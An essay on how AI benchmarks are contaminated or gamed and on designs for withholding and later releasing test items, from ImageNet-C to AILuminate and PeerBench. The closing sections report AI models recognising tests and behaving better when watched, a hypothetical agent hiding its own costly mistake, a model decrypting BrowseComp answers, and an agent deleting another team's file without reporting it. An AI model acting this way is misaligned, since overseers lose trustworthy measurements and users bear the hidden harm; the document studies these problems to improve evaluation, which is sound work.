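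|---|---|---|
| Deleting copies of test items from the training data | Recall of the exact item | A reworded or translated copy, or the item's source |
| Using only events after the model's training cut-off date | Recall of the outcome | A new item on a familiar pattern, or a web search during the test |
| Paraphrasing items or changing names and numbers | Reliance on the original wording | Knowledge of the source or outcome, or a web search |
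| Keeping the test set private | Training on the items | Public sources, known outcomes, familiar patterns, or answers found during the test |
| Cutting off network access | A web search during the test | Answers left in the test environment, or an escape from it |

The first defence is very vulnerable to rewording. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. The date defence depends on the developer's statement of when training data ended, which outsiders usually can't verify.

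The table weakens the case for secrecy, because Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. A private forecasting test built from the 2021 Texas storm would be contaminated from the start, since the demand records are public. Using a private test can also expose it. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

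Defenders of secrecy can reply that the claim applies to tests whose items are private but whose sources and format are public. If an evaluator also withholds the generator and the scenario parameters, developers will find it harder to produce similar items, which limits distributional contamination too. But this requires more secrecy than ARC Prize practises, because developers can learn the format from its public tasks.

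Angulo and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and recommend publishing generators. They argue that static items eventually leak, while a generator lets anyone make fresh ones. Fresh items expose a model that has memorised old ones. Angulo and colleagues also list regeneration as a remedy for distributional contamination. This is less convincing, because a developer can train on the generator's output until the model learns the pattern. The forecaster that always predicts −10 °C would do well on every fresh item from the same generator.

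### Tests that work only if the model believes them

Some safety tests measure what a model chooses to do, and their results mean little unless the model takes the scenario as real. In a hypothetical test, an AI agent that handles a company's invoices discovers that its own mistake has cost a client money and that nobody has noticed. The test records whether the agent reports the mistake. The evaluator has to keep the scenario itself secret, because the right answer is obvious and hiding an answer key would not protect the test.

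Suppose the agent conceals the mistake in 20% of runs when it believes the situation and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $r$ of the runs, the evaluator observes concealment at a rate of

$$20\% \times (1-r)$$

When $r$ is 10%, the test result is 18%. If publication raises $r$ to 75%, the result falls to 5%, although the agent would behave no better at work. The agent then looks safer than it is, and a customer may not discover this until the agent conceals a real mistake.

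A model that has read even a short description of a test scenario, such as "the agent's own mistake, a cost to the client, no witnesses", might recognise the same plot with a different company and sum. A developer could also train the model to admit its mistake in this one situation, and a released scenario generator would supply all the examples needed. Changing the names in the scenario would do little to prevent either problem.

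Angulo and colleagues leave evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, out of their taxonomy because no information about the answer reaches the model, but they regard it as a similar threat to measurement. The July 2026 incident offers some evidence that agents act on their beliefs about a test. Agents that could already generate valid flags kept working because they believed the scorer also checked how they had found the flags. Investigators from Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR found that the scorer made no such check.

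That was a hacking test with safeguards deliberately relaxed, so it is weak evidence of how often models recognise tests of honesty. It also shows a limit of secrecy, because the agents formed their belief without being told how the scoring worked. A model might likewise recognise an unpublished scenario from implausible details, so evaluators need scenarios that are realistic as well as secret.

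### The costs that defenders accept

Outsiders can't replicate a result on tasks they don't have. Cruz and Aji add that closed tests make it harder to tell why a score changed or what the field can learn from it, and they propose keeping tasks sealed only until scoring ends. ARC Prize partly addresses the replication problem by letting anyone run the public tasks with the same code. When it verifies an outside submission, it also requires the public and semi-private scores to agree within 3 percentage points for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

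ARC Prize also tracks the gap between the two sets over time, because a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But gaps are hard to interpret. An early ARC Prize post, *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, reported that the public evaluation tasks seemed easier than the private ones. It listed contamination and overfitting as possible causes, but also small samples and uneven difficulty.

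Readers also have to trust whoever holds the test, and FrontierMath gave them reason for doubt. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions outside a holdout set, which Epoch AI used to address concerns about scores. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open and promised to disclose funding and data access from the start in future work.

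ARC Prize has adopted rules to prevent favouritism. It names its donors, gives sponsors no access to withheld tasks, and bars staff with an interest in a laboratory from decisions about testing that laboratory's models. It also publishes results within 30 days, so a sponsor can't delay a bad one indefinitely. An independent panel of academics reviews the methods, though not each result. These rules offer reasonable protection against favouritism but less against honest mistakes in the tasks, like those Epoch AI had to address in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026.

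Testers can keep scenarios secret and still publish the run conditions. ARC Prize and Epoch AI largely publish theirs, but few other testers publish as much. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine published evaluations, and in the final count only 13% of 38 documents fully described the harness and the effort allowed. The figure is approximate because the coders initially disagreed on about half of the documents they compared. All twelve system cards from developers in the sample mentioned these conditions, but none described them fully.

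## Publishing part of a test, or publishing it later

An evaluator can divide a test into public and private parts by publishing the run conditions and withholding the items. Evaluators can also divide the items and their scenario parameters, by showing different parts to different readers or releasing them at different times. The aim of this staged disclosure is to let outsiders check the test while preventing models from training on the items or looking up answers during the test, and preventing developers from tuning to the conditions.

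Benchmark makers already offer several levels of access to test data. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek et al., 2025) lists five for a proposed registry of European benchmarks: public, public without the answers, private with access for researchers, private and closed, and a category for other cases, such as tests whose tasks keep changing. Publishing the questions without the answers helps only if a model can't find the answers elsewhere. The Texas demand records, for example, are public. The five levels also don't distinguish a test that stays closed permanently from one that opens after a month.

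### Withholding some combinations of parameters

Zhao and colleagues accept that developers may optimise for the exact parameter values published with a benchmark. Their main defence relies on the requirement that parameters can be combined. The evaluator publishes what each parameter means but withholds some combinations and tests models on those. They add that this defence gets stronger with more parameters.

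They don't give a worked example, but the cold-spell test can serve as one. Suppose it has five parameters: how far the temperature falls, how fast it falls, when the thermometer outage starts, how long the outage lasts, and the hour the forecast is due. With four levels each, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. The evaluator publishes 824 of them and withholds 200. A forecaster that has memorised the published combinations will do worse on the withheld ones, and the gap between its scores will reveal the memorisation.

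The gap may not reveal other kinds of gaming. If the effects of the parameters simply add up, the forecaster's expected error is

$$E = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_k + d_l + e_m$$

where $\mu$ is the error with every parameter at its lowest level and each of the other terms is the extra error from one parameter at its chosen level. This formula contains only 16 unknown numbers: the baseline and three increases for each of five parameters. The 824 public combinations are more than enough to estimate them. A developer who reduces each increase separately will therefore also do well on all 200 withheld combinations, which use the same levels. The forecaster could still fail in an outage longer than any in the test. The design therefore detects only failures that arise from interaction, when parameters together cause more or less error than the sum of their separate effects.

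Some interactions between conditions are large. A forecaster that carries the last temperature reading forward does well when the temperature falls and the thermometers work, or when the thermometers fail in steady weather. Its error of 24,000 megawatts in the cold-spell item arises because the temperature falls while the thermometers are out.

But withholding 200 combinations at random would hardly conceal this. The deepest fall and the longest outage occur together in 64 of the 1,024 combinations, and about 50 of those would still be public. Withholding every combination of the deepest fall with any of the three longest outages would be better. That is only 192 combinations, and it would leave developers with no public example of deep cold with a long outage.

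Developers could make their own examples, however, if the evaluator also published the code for the failure operator. The withheld combinations are the ones missing from the public list, so anyone with the code and the levels could generate them. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to withhold the code or test at levels that the public version doesn't include. Adding parameters would help a little, since ten parameters with four levels each give over a million combinations, but a developer could still train on a random sample and learn the common interactions.

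Withholding a whole scenario type gives stronger protection. The evaluator might publish items in which thermometers give no reading and withhold those in which they give a wrong one. Developers can't construct the withheld items by recombining the published ones. In the TS-Fault benchmark, temporary faults barely changed the ranking of models, while lasting changes altered it substantially, so tuning a model for one type may not help much with another. However, a utility can't compare the withheld faults with those in its own records, and outside engineers can't find mistakes in how the evaluator simulated them.

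Zhao and colleagues also argue that secrecy conceals overfitting but doesn't prevent it. This is too strong, because an evaluator can detect some overfitting without publishing any parameters, by comparing scores on public and private items as ARC Prize does. Zhao and colleagues' defence, which is to withhold some combinations, also conflicts with their rule that evaluators should release every test item with its parameters. An evaluator could follow both by releasing the withheld combinations after testing.

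### A practice set and an official set

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, gives different readers different amounts of its AILuminate test. The test uses more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard to measure whether language models respond safely. MLCommons describes the public demo set as 10% of the practice set, which implies the approximate sizes of the two larger sets:

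| Part | Prompts | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Demo set | 1,200 | Anyone, under a licence that allows reuse with credit |
| Practice set, which includes the demo set | About 12,000 | People who request it from MLCommons |
| Official set | About 12,000 | MLCommons, which runs the official test |

MLCommons also publishes documentation of the hazard categories and an open-source tool for running the prompts. Outsiders can judge whether the categories are sensible and whether a sample of prompts fits them, but they can't inspect the prompts behind an official score.

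The consortium keeps the official set private so that developers can't train on its prompts. It designed the practice and official sets to be statistically equivalent in their coverage of the hazards. This makes a gap between the two scores easier to interpret than the gap in ARC Prize's scores, because ARC Prize's public tasks seemed easier than its private ones. If a model responds safely to 90% of prompts, and the two sets are equally hard and have 12,000 prompts each, chance alone will produce a gap of more than about 0.8 points only one time in twenty. A larger gap in favour of the practice set would suggest that the model had memorised that set.

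Statistical equivalence also helps a developer tune a model, because the practice set provides thousands of examples of the kind of prompt in the official set. One model might learn to recognise dangerous requests in general, which the test is meant to encourage, while another learns only the style in which MLCommons writes them. Both would do well on both sets, and the gap between each model's practice and official scores would be close to zero. An evaluator would need prompts from a different source to tell the two models apart.

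MLCommons discourages developers from training directly on the demo set but can't enforce this once the prompts are public. The official set is better protected, but a developer that hosts its own model still receives the prompts, as with ARC Prize's semi-private tasks.

### Sealing a test until the scores are in

Cruz and Aji propose an LLM Olympiad, which nobody has run yet. Its organisers would hide more before the test and release more afterwards. They would first announce the rules, such as the input format, the time limit for each item and the scoring method. They would keep the tasks and the types of task secret, so a developer wouldn't know whether to prepare for logic puzzles or for extracting facts from a report. Each developer would submit one fixed version of its model before the organisers ran any tasks, so it couldn't try many versions on the test and report the best.

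The organisers would also publish a hash of the encrypted test. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. When the organisers release the test, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they didn't alter the tasks after seeing the results. The test is encrypted first because a hash of unencrypted tasks could reveal them. If an evaluator published a hash of the five unencrypted parameters for each cold-spell item, a developer could hash all 1,024 combinations and see which ones matched.

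After scoring, the organisers would first publish the rankings with a short analysis. They would then release the tasks, the scoring code, the harness and a record of each run, including the model version, limits and number of failures. In the plan for a pilot, this second release follows within two to four weeks. For models that run on their developers' servers, the organisers might release only summary records, such as error counts. They could also delay or redact tasks that would help attackers.

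Cruz and Aji would also ask whoever submits a task to describe the mistakes it is meant to reveal. If published, these descriptions would be the closest thing in the scheme to a disclosed failure scenario. The proposal doesn't list them among the materials for release, but adding them would take little work. Without them, readers would have to infer what each task was meant to test.

If the tasks stay secret until their release, this design blocks training on them and makes it very hard to tune a model to them. The organisers can prevent a model from looking up answers only if they run it themselves. Cruz and Aji concede that they couldn't detect a hosted model secretly sending questions to other tools, and they would report hosted models' results separately. Once the tasks are released, a model that appears six months later may have trained on them, so the organisers would need a new set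 to test it. The pilot would have five to ten tasks, which is few for judging a general-purpose model.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a continuous version called PeerBench, in which outside contributors write the tests. They compare it to a supervised school examination and have built a prototype. It works as follows:

1. A contributor submits a secret test with its scoring code. The central server records a cryptographic commitment to both, which works like the Olympiad's hash.
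2. The contributor runs the test on every registered model, and each model takes it once.
3. At least three reviewers see small random portions as images they can't copy. They rate the test from −1 to 2, and these ratings help determine its weight in the overall scores.
4. The test joins a pool of fixed size. As new tests arrive, the server retires those with no weight, or the oldest if all have some.
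5. On retirement, the server publishes the test data, the score logs, the reviews and the models' responses.

How soon a test is published therefore depends on how quickly new tests arrive. If the pool holds 50 tests and two arrive each week, a typical test will stay secret for about 25 weeks. If contributors stop submitting, the remaining tests will stay secret indefinitely.

PeerBench releases more of the models' output than the Olympiad would, because it includes responses from hosted models. Outsiders can check whether the scorer marked each answer correctly. During the secret period, though, only the contributor and a few reviewers can find a fault, and the reviewers see just part of the test. A contributor's reputation can also compensate for poor reviews. The weight of a test is

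$$w = \max\{0,\ 0.7q + 0.3\min(2,\ \rho/100)\}$$

where $q$ is the average rating and $\rho$ the contributor's reputation. A test rated 0 by its reviewers still has a weight of 0.6 if its contributor's reputation is 200 or higher, compared with a maximum of 2. A faulty test from a respected contributor could therefore affect the rankings for months before publication exposed it.

Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that questions can also leak to developers during the secret period, because the prototype scores new models as soon as they arrive. If a developer's model takes a test in January, the questions go to the developer's servers. A successor submitted in March, while the test is still in the pool, may have trained on them. Testing all registered models at the same time on the same new items, then retiring those items, prevents this. However, it makes results from different rounds harder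 to compare, and developers have to wait for the next round. The researchers intend to support both methods.

PeerBench is also meant to run models in a sealed environment, but its prototype sends questions to the model developers' own servers, so a hosted model could search the web during a test. For now, PeerBench does more to make tests open afterwards than to protect them beforehand.

### Replacing the items

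Evaluators can also keep a test useful by renewing it. Dynabench, a language benchmark from 2021, had people write questions that a current model got wrong and used them to refresh the test, so every item recorded an actual failure. Wohnig and colleagues say its central infrastructure and the difficulty of collecting enough questions from people limited its reach.

Choosing test items because a model failed them also makes comparisons between models unfair. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that can each solve half of all tasks. If an evaluator keeps only the tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second zero, although they are equally able. A Dynabench question can be unfair in the same way to the model its writer was trying to fool. Readers can correct for this only if they know which model that was, so evaluators should publish how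 they chose the items even when they withhold the items themselves.

LiveBench, which began in 2024, draws its questions from recent sources, updates them monthly and publishes them after the evaluation. Developers can still learn the recurring types of question, and Wohnig and colleagues rate LiveBench's resistance to contamination as only partial.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, renews the tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the items private. The tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks of misuse, safeguards and the behaviour of AI agents. The company publishes a report for each of 78 models, describes what each benchmark measures, and lets anyone reuse its charts and the data behind them. It says it keeps the items private "so they stay out of training data," and the tracker's front page gives no date for their release. Some of the attacks, such as those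 that seek help with chemical weapons, would also be dangerous to publish.

New attacks come from public contests, in which people try to make anonymous models break their rules. Gray Swan has held 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which about 157,000 succeeded. The contests give the company far more material than a small team could write. But these attacks are less secret than items written in-house, because contestants know the ones they wrote and developers that host a contest model may be able to see them too.

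One of the tracker's benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The example shows readers what counts as cheating, but developers could also train on it. Since each scenario contributes a twenty-fifth of the score, learning this one could improve a result by up to four percentage points. That is much less than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%), but more than the difference between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%). An evaluator with so few scenarios could publish examples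 that don't count towards the score.

### What each design blocks

The designs can work together. For the Texas test, an evaluator could publish the parameter definitions and a practice set now, withhold the 192 combinations of deep cold and long outages along with the code, and release both after scoring a fixed group of models. Each design on its own leaves at least one gap:

| Design | Training on the items | Tuning to the conditions | Looking up answers | What outsiders can check |
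|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld combinations | Blocked for withheld items if the code is private | Blocked only where parameters interact | Possible if the source data are public | Parameters and public items, immediately |
| Withheld scenario type | Blocked for that type | Mostly blocked for that type | Possible if the source data are public | Published types only |
| AILuminate | Blocked for official prompts unless a host keeps them | Possible with the practice set | No answer key to find | Hazard categories and sample prompts |
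| LLM Olympiad | Blocked until release | Mostly blocked, since task types are secret | Blocked only for models the organisers run | Tasks, code and run records, weeks after scoring |
| PeerBench prototype | Possible if the developer's earlier model took the test | Partly blocked by new tests | Possible for hosted models | Tests, reviews and responses, after retirement |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Mostly blocked, but contest attacks may leak | Partly blocked by new attacks | No answer key for the safeguard tests | Scores and descriptions of the benchmarks |

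## Do developers and models adapt to published test conditions?

Staged disclosure is worthwhile only if developers or models adapt to what evaluators publish. Adaptation can mean fitting, in which a model improves much more under the published conditions than under others. It can also mean that a model memorises particular test items or recognises that it is being tested. The best measurements of fitting come from image recognition, where researchers published a full set of stress conditions in 2019 and then spent years training models to withstand them.

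### Fifteen image corruptions

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C to measure how well image classifiers work on degraded images. It applies 15 corruptions to photos from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photo has 75 degraded versions. CIFAR-10-C does the same for small images in ten categories.

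Everyone had the names and severities of the ImageNet-C corruptions and the code, and so had both the scenario parameters and the failure operator. By convention, developers didn't train on the test corruptions, but many used data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training pictures), and their models' scores on ImageNet-C improved a great deal. These models are now old, but the case is unusually clear because both the test conditions and the training methods are public.

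### Measuring how closely training resembles the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, investigated whether augmentation worked because the altered training pictures looked like the test pictures. They first needed a measure of resemblance. A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a category. For any alteration $t$, such as a blur, they averaged the change it makes to those features over a fixed sample of pictures $x$:

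$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the feature list for picture $x$. They then defined the minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|$$

$A$ is a large random sample of alterations from the scheme. The formula gives the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest alteration in that sample. Suppose there are only two features, a blur's average effect is at (4, 1), and a scheme produces alterations at (0, 3), (1, −2) and (4, 2). The distances are about 4.5, 4.2 and 1, so the minimal sample distance is 1. In their measurements, Mintun and colleagues used 100 pictures, 100 samples of each corruption and 100,000 alterations.

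They chose the closest alteration instead of the average one because of a small experiment. They trained models on a mixture of two test corruptions, motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), and tested them on the noise. The error stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero. A model can therefore do well on a test condition after training on very few examples that resemble it, and a developer could include those examples unintentionally.

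For the main experiment, they used nine simple image alterations, five that move or distort the picture and four that change its colours. They treated each of the $2^9 = 512$ possible subsets as an augmentation scheme, trained a model on CIFAR-10 with each one, and measured its error on every corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, brightness not among them, the rank correlation between the scheme's distance from the corruption and the model's error was above 0.6, so schemes that came closer to a corruption usually produced models that handled it better.

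Some of that correlation may reflect variety, since a scheme with more kinds of alteration is likely to come closer to any given corruption and may also train a better model for other reasons. But two details support resemblance as a cause. Adding "solarise", which inverts the brighter pixels, brought schemes much closer to impulse noise but barely changed their distance from motion blur. Adding a few similar alterations also reduced the error far more than adding many dissimilar ones increased it.

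### Ten new corruptions

If the gains come from resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and concentric waves, and kept the ten farthest from the originals in feature space. They set the severities so that a model with standard training would make about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. They settled on the selection method before seeing how the augmented models performed.

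The next table gives their results for ImageNet. The last column is each method's improvement on the new corruptions divided by its improvement on the old ones, both measured relative to standard training.

| Training method | What it does to training photos | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary cropping and flipping | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
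| AutoAugment | Applies a learned recipe of simple edits | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints them in artistic styles | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | Blends several simple edits | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| ANT | Adds noise learned to mislead the model | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | Passes them through an altered neural network | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
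| DeepAugment with AugMix | Combines the two | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Every method still beat standard training, but all of them lost at least a third of their advantage. The shares for ANT and DeepAugment are less precise because those models were already trained, with different settings. Patch Gaussian and AugMix differed by 0.1 points on the old test, but on the new corruptions AugMix is ahead by 4.2 points and Patch Gaussian comes last of the seven.

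CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern with smaller losses. AugMix cut the error from 27.0% to 11.1% on the old corruptions and from 27.1% to 16.0% on the new ones, so it kept about 70% of its gain. AutoAugment kept 80% and Patch Gaussian kept 33%.

Patch Gaussian is unlikely to have lost 7.3 points just because the new corruptions are harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as more training data or a different architecture. Three made fewer errors on the new set than on the old one, and the largest increase among the other two was 1.1 points.

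The size of the loss depends on which new corruptions the test contains. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely better than the 57.4% for standard training, while AugMix would still be about three points ahead. So ten corruptions are too few to say precisely how robust any of these models is to new corruptions.

### Why banning the test corruptions wasn't enough

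Researchers knew that training on the test corruptions would make the test meaningless, so they usually excluded them from training. This failed because different operations can produce similar pictures. Motion blur was excluded, but shifting a picture was not. AugMix overlays several altered copies of a picture, and copies shifted by different amounts look like a blur when overlaid. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise during training, helped with "glass blur", which resembles noise because it scrambles nearby pixels.

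*PRIME*, by Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), is an even clearer example. Their method randomly alters training images using three families of changes: filters, spatial distortions and colour changes. They left out added noise because most benchmarks of this kind forbid training on it. Yet on a 100-category version of ImageNet-C, training with the colour changes alone raised a model's accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%. They inspected the training images and found that blending colour-changed copies with the original had produced something very close to noise.

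Modas and colleagues set the strength of PRIME's alterations by looking at pictures, and they aimed to cover as many kinds of distortion as possible. Even so, PRIME kept only about 61% of its gain on the dissimilar corruptions with the full ImageNet, and 45% with the 100-category version. A method can therefore fit the test without anyone trying to exploit it. Selection is probably part of the reason, since a training method that does well on the field's standard benchmark is more likely to be published and copied.

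Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruptions as a dataset, with developers tuning on one group and reporting results on a dissimilar group. Machine-learning researchers would not trust a result from 15 examples without a separate test set, and ImageNet-C has only 15 main corruption types. It also has four extra corruptions intended for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues warn that these are too similar to the main 15. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one model to another, still uses this split. It trains the first model on the main corruptions and tests the second on the extra four, which include speckle noise and Gaussian blur. The first model has already trained on three other kinds of noise and four other kinds of blur, so the second model's success on these is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar conditions.

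For the cold-spell test, this is a reason to withhold a whole type of scenario, such as thermometers that report the wrong temperature, rather than some combinations of the published parameters.

### Gains that carried over to real photographs

For a user, though, it matters less whether a model copes with sparkles than whether it copes with the faults that real cameras produce. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 1,000 blurry photos from the picture-sharing site Flickr and compared errors on them with errors on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs:

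| Model | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blurry photos |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65% | 58.7% |
| Pretraining on ten times as much labelled data | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training (on worst-case small changes) | 74% | 71.6% |

The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 across all ten models in the paper's comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness." They had an interest in that conclusion, since Hendrycks helped to create ImageNet-C, AugMix and DeepAugment, but the figures support it for the ranking of models.

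The improvements were smaller on real photos than on simulated blur. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on real photos from Flickr. AugMix alone reduced it by 11 points on simulated blur and 4.3 on real photos. Extra pretraining, which was not aimed at any particular corruption, kept a larger share of its gain, with reductions of 6 and 3.9 points. Fitting to the simulated test may explain part of this difference, but the Flickr photos could also be hard for reasons unrelated to blur, which would limit how much any method could help.

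The gains often disappeared when the test images differed in ways other than blur and texture. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to identify types of business from North American storefronts and tested them on storefronts in France. The error was 56.7% with standard training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. But on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error from 63.9% to 53.2%.

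Mintun and colleagues propose that robustness carries over when the new condition resembles the ones in training, which would explain both sets of results. On that account, publishing test conditions does little harm if those conditions resemble the faults users will meet. A developer who tunes a model to the ImageNet-C blurs gets one that handles real blur somewhat better. The harm comes when readers treat the score as evidence about conditions the test did not cover.

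### Corruption tests in 2025 and 2026

Five years after Mintun and colleagues published the dissimilar set, researchers often report results on it alongside the original, ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that finds the internal features that change least when a picture is damaged and gives the model more variations of them. It reports mean corruption error, which scales each error against that of an early neural network; lower is better. For an ordinary 50-layer network, the method lowered this error by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and 1.2 on the dissimilar set. Combined with AugMix, it lowered the error by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it by 0.6 on the dissimilar set.

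The results include ten models of modest size for which the same comparison is possible. Nine of them gained more on ImageNet-C than on the dissimilar set, while VGG19, an older network, showed the opposite pattern. The average gains were 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 0.9 on the dissimilar set. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, so it is weaker evidence of fitting than the 2021 experiments, but it does show that a single score on the familiar corruptions would exaggerate progress. The dissimilar set is now public too, so developers can also fit their models to it.

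ImageNet-C has a different problem as a test for models trained on images from the whole web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of web images, and easily found photos with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression. Training on LAION therefore exposes a model to most of the test conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich couldn't have prevented this by keeping their corruptions secret, because blurry photos are common. Secrecy can protect a test condition only if developers are unlikely to come across it anyway.

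Li and colleagues responded with six deliberately odd distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, for instance, and another covers it in stickers. They then did openly what a developer who wanted a high score might do quietly, and trained a large model on about 336,000 pictures with exactly these distortions. Its average accuracy over the six rose from about 57% to 88%:

| Distortion | Before training on it | After |
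|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The experiment was meant to prove that the pictures remained recognisable, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on the set for anything except analysis. But it also gives the best estimate here of how much deliberate fitting can improve a score, which is about 30 points when the developer has the exact failure operator. Li and colleagues didn't test the retrained model on other unfamiliar distortions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was general.

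Li and colleagues also write that, according to Mintun and colleagues, the augmentation methods worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C. That claim is too strong, since most of the methods kept between a third and two-thirds of their gains. Li and colleagues also found evidence of real progress. They showed the six distortions to 19 people, and the best models, without special training, matched or beat the best person on most of them, whereas humans had been far ahead a few years earlier.

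### Fresh questions for language models

Researchers can estimate how much language models gain from memorised test questions by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, because otherwise the gap in scores may reflect a difference in difficulty.

In *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), Haimes and colleagues dealt with this by building what they call a retro-holdout. They wrote new questions to match the part of the TruthfulQA benchmark that covers common misconceptions, and used statistical tests to check that the new set was indistinguishable from the old one. They then tested twenty language models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public TruthfulQA questions.

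Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did something similar, also in 2024, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Scores fell by up to about 8 points on their new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the public problems tended to drop further. The leading models showed little or no drop. Scores were inflated very unevenly, so subtracting the same amount from every score would have penalised the models that had learned arithmetic. Angulo and colleagues cite later evidence that inflation varies with model size, so it can also change the order of a leaderboard.

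These comparisons can miss fitting to a benchmark, since a model that has learned the benchmark's style also does well on new questions in that style. Angulo and colleagues point to experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which models that scored highly on newly written word problems often failed after the experimenters changed the names and numbers or added an irrelevant clause. The models could not have memorised new problems, so they must have relied on something about the problems' form.

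Angulo and colleagues recommend testing for this directly by choosing, before scoring, changes that a competent model should handle, and then reporting results on both the original and altered items. They treat a gap larger than chance would explain as evidence of fitting, but not as proof. In the cold-spell test, the evaluator could have the temperature fall to −8 °C instead of −10 °C and recompute the right answer. A forecaster that had learned to expect −10 °C would overestimate demand by about 4,800 megawatts.

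Both 2024 studies used models that are now well out of date, so their figures are better evidence that inflation occurs than of its size in current systems.

### Models that notice the test

A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to measure because it takes place inside the model. One approach is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI did this in September 2025 while testing whether models broke rules covertly. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

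That is enough to change a test result. The imaginary agent described earlier conceals its mistake in 20% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. Its measured concealment rate would fall from 19.6% to 15.9% over such a training run without any change in how it behaves at work. Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence that awareness of a test reduces covert behaviour, so the calculation's basic assumption is sound, although real models won't match it exactly.

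The 20.6% figure may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The figure also comes from a single training run and doesn't show that published scenarios were responsible. As a model gets better at reasoning, it will probably also get better at noticing that an email is implausible or that a company has no history.

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark in which models search the web for obscure facts. OpenAI published the questions and answers in encrypted form. In 2026, Anthropic reported that on a few questions, its model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was probably being tested, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers.

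In this case, recognizing the test led the model to cheat, but publication contributed only to the cheating. The model suspected a test because of how the questions were phrased. If the answers had never been online, even in encrypted form, it would still have correctly suspected a test but would have had no answers to look up.

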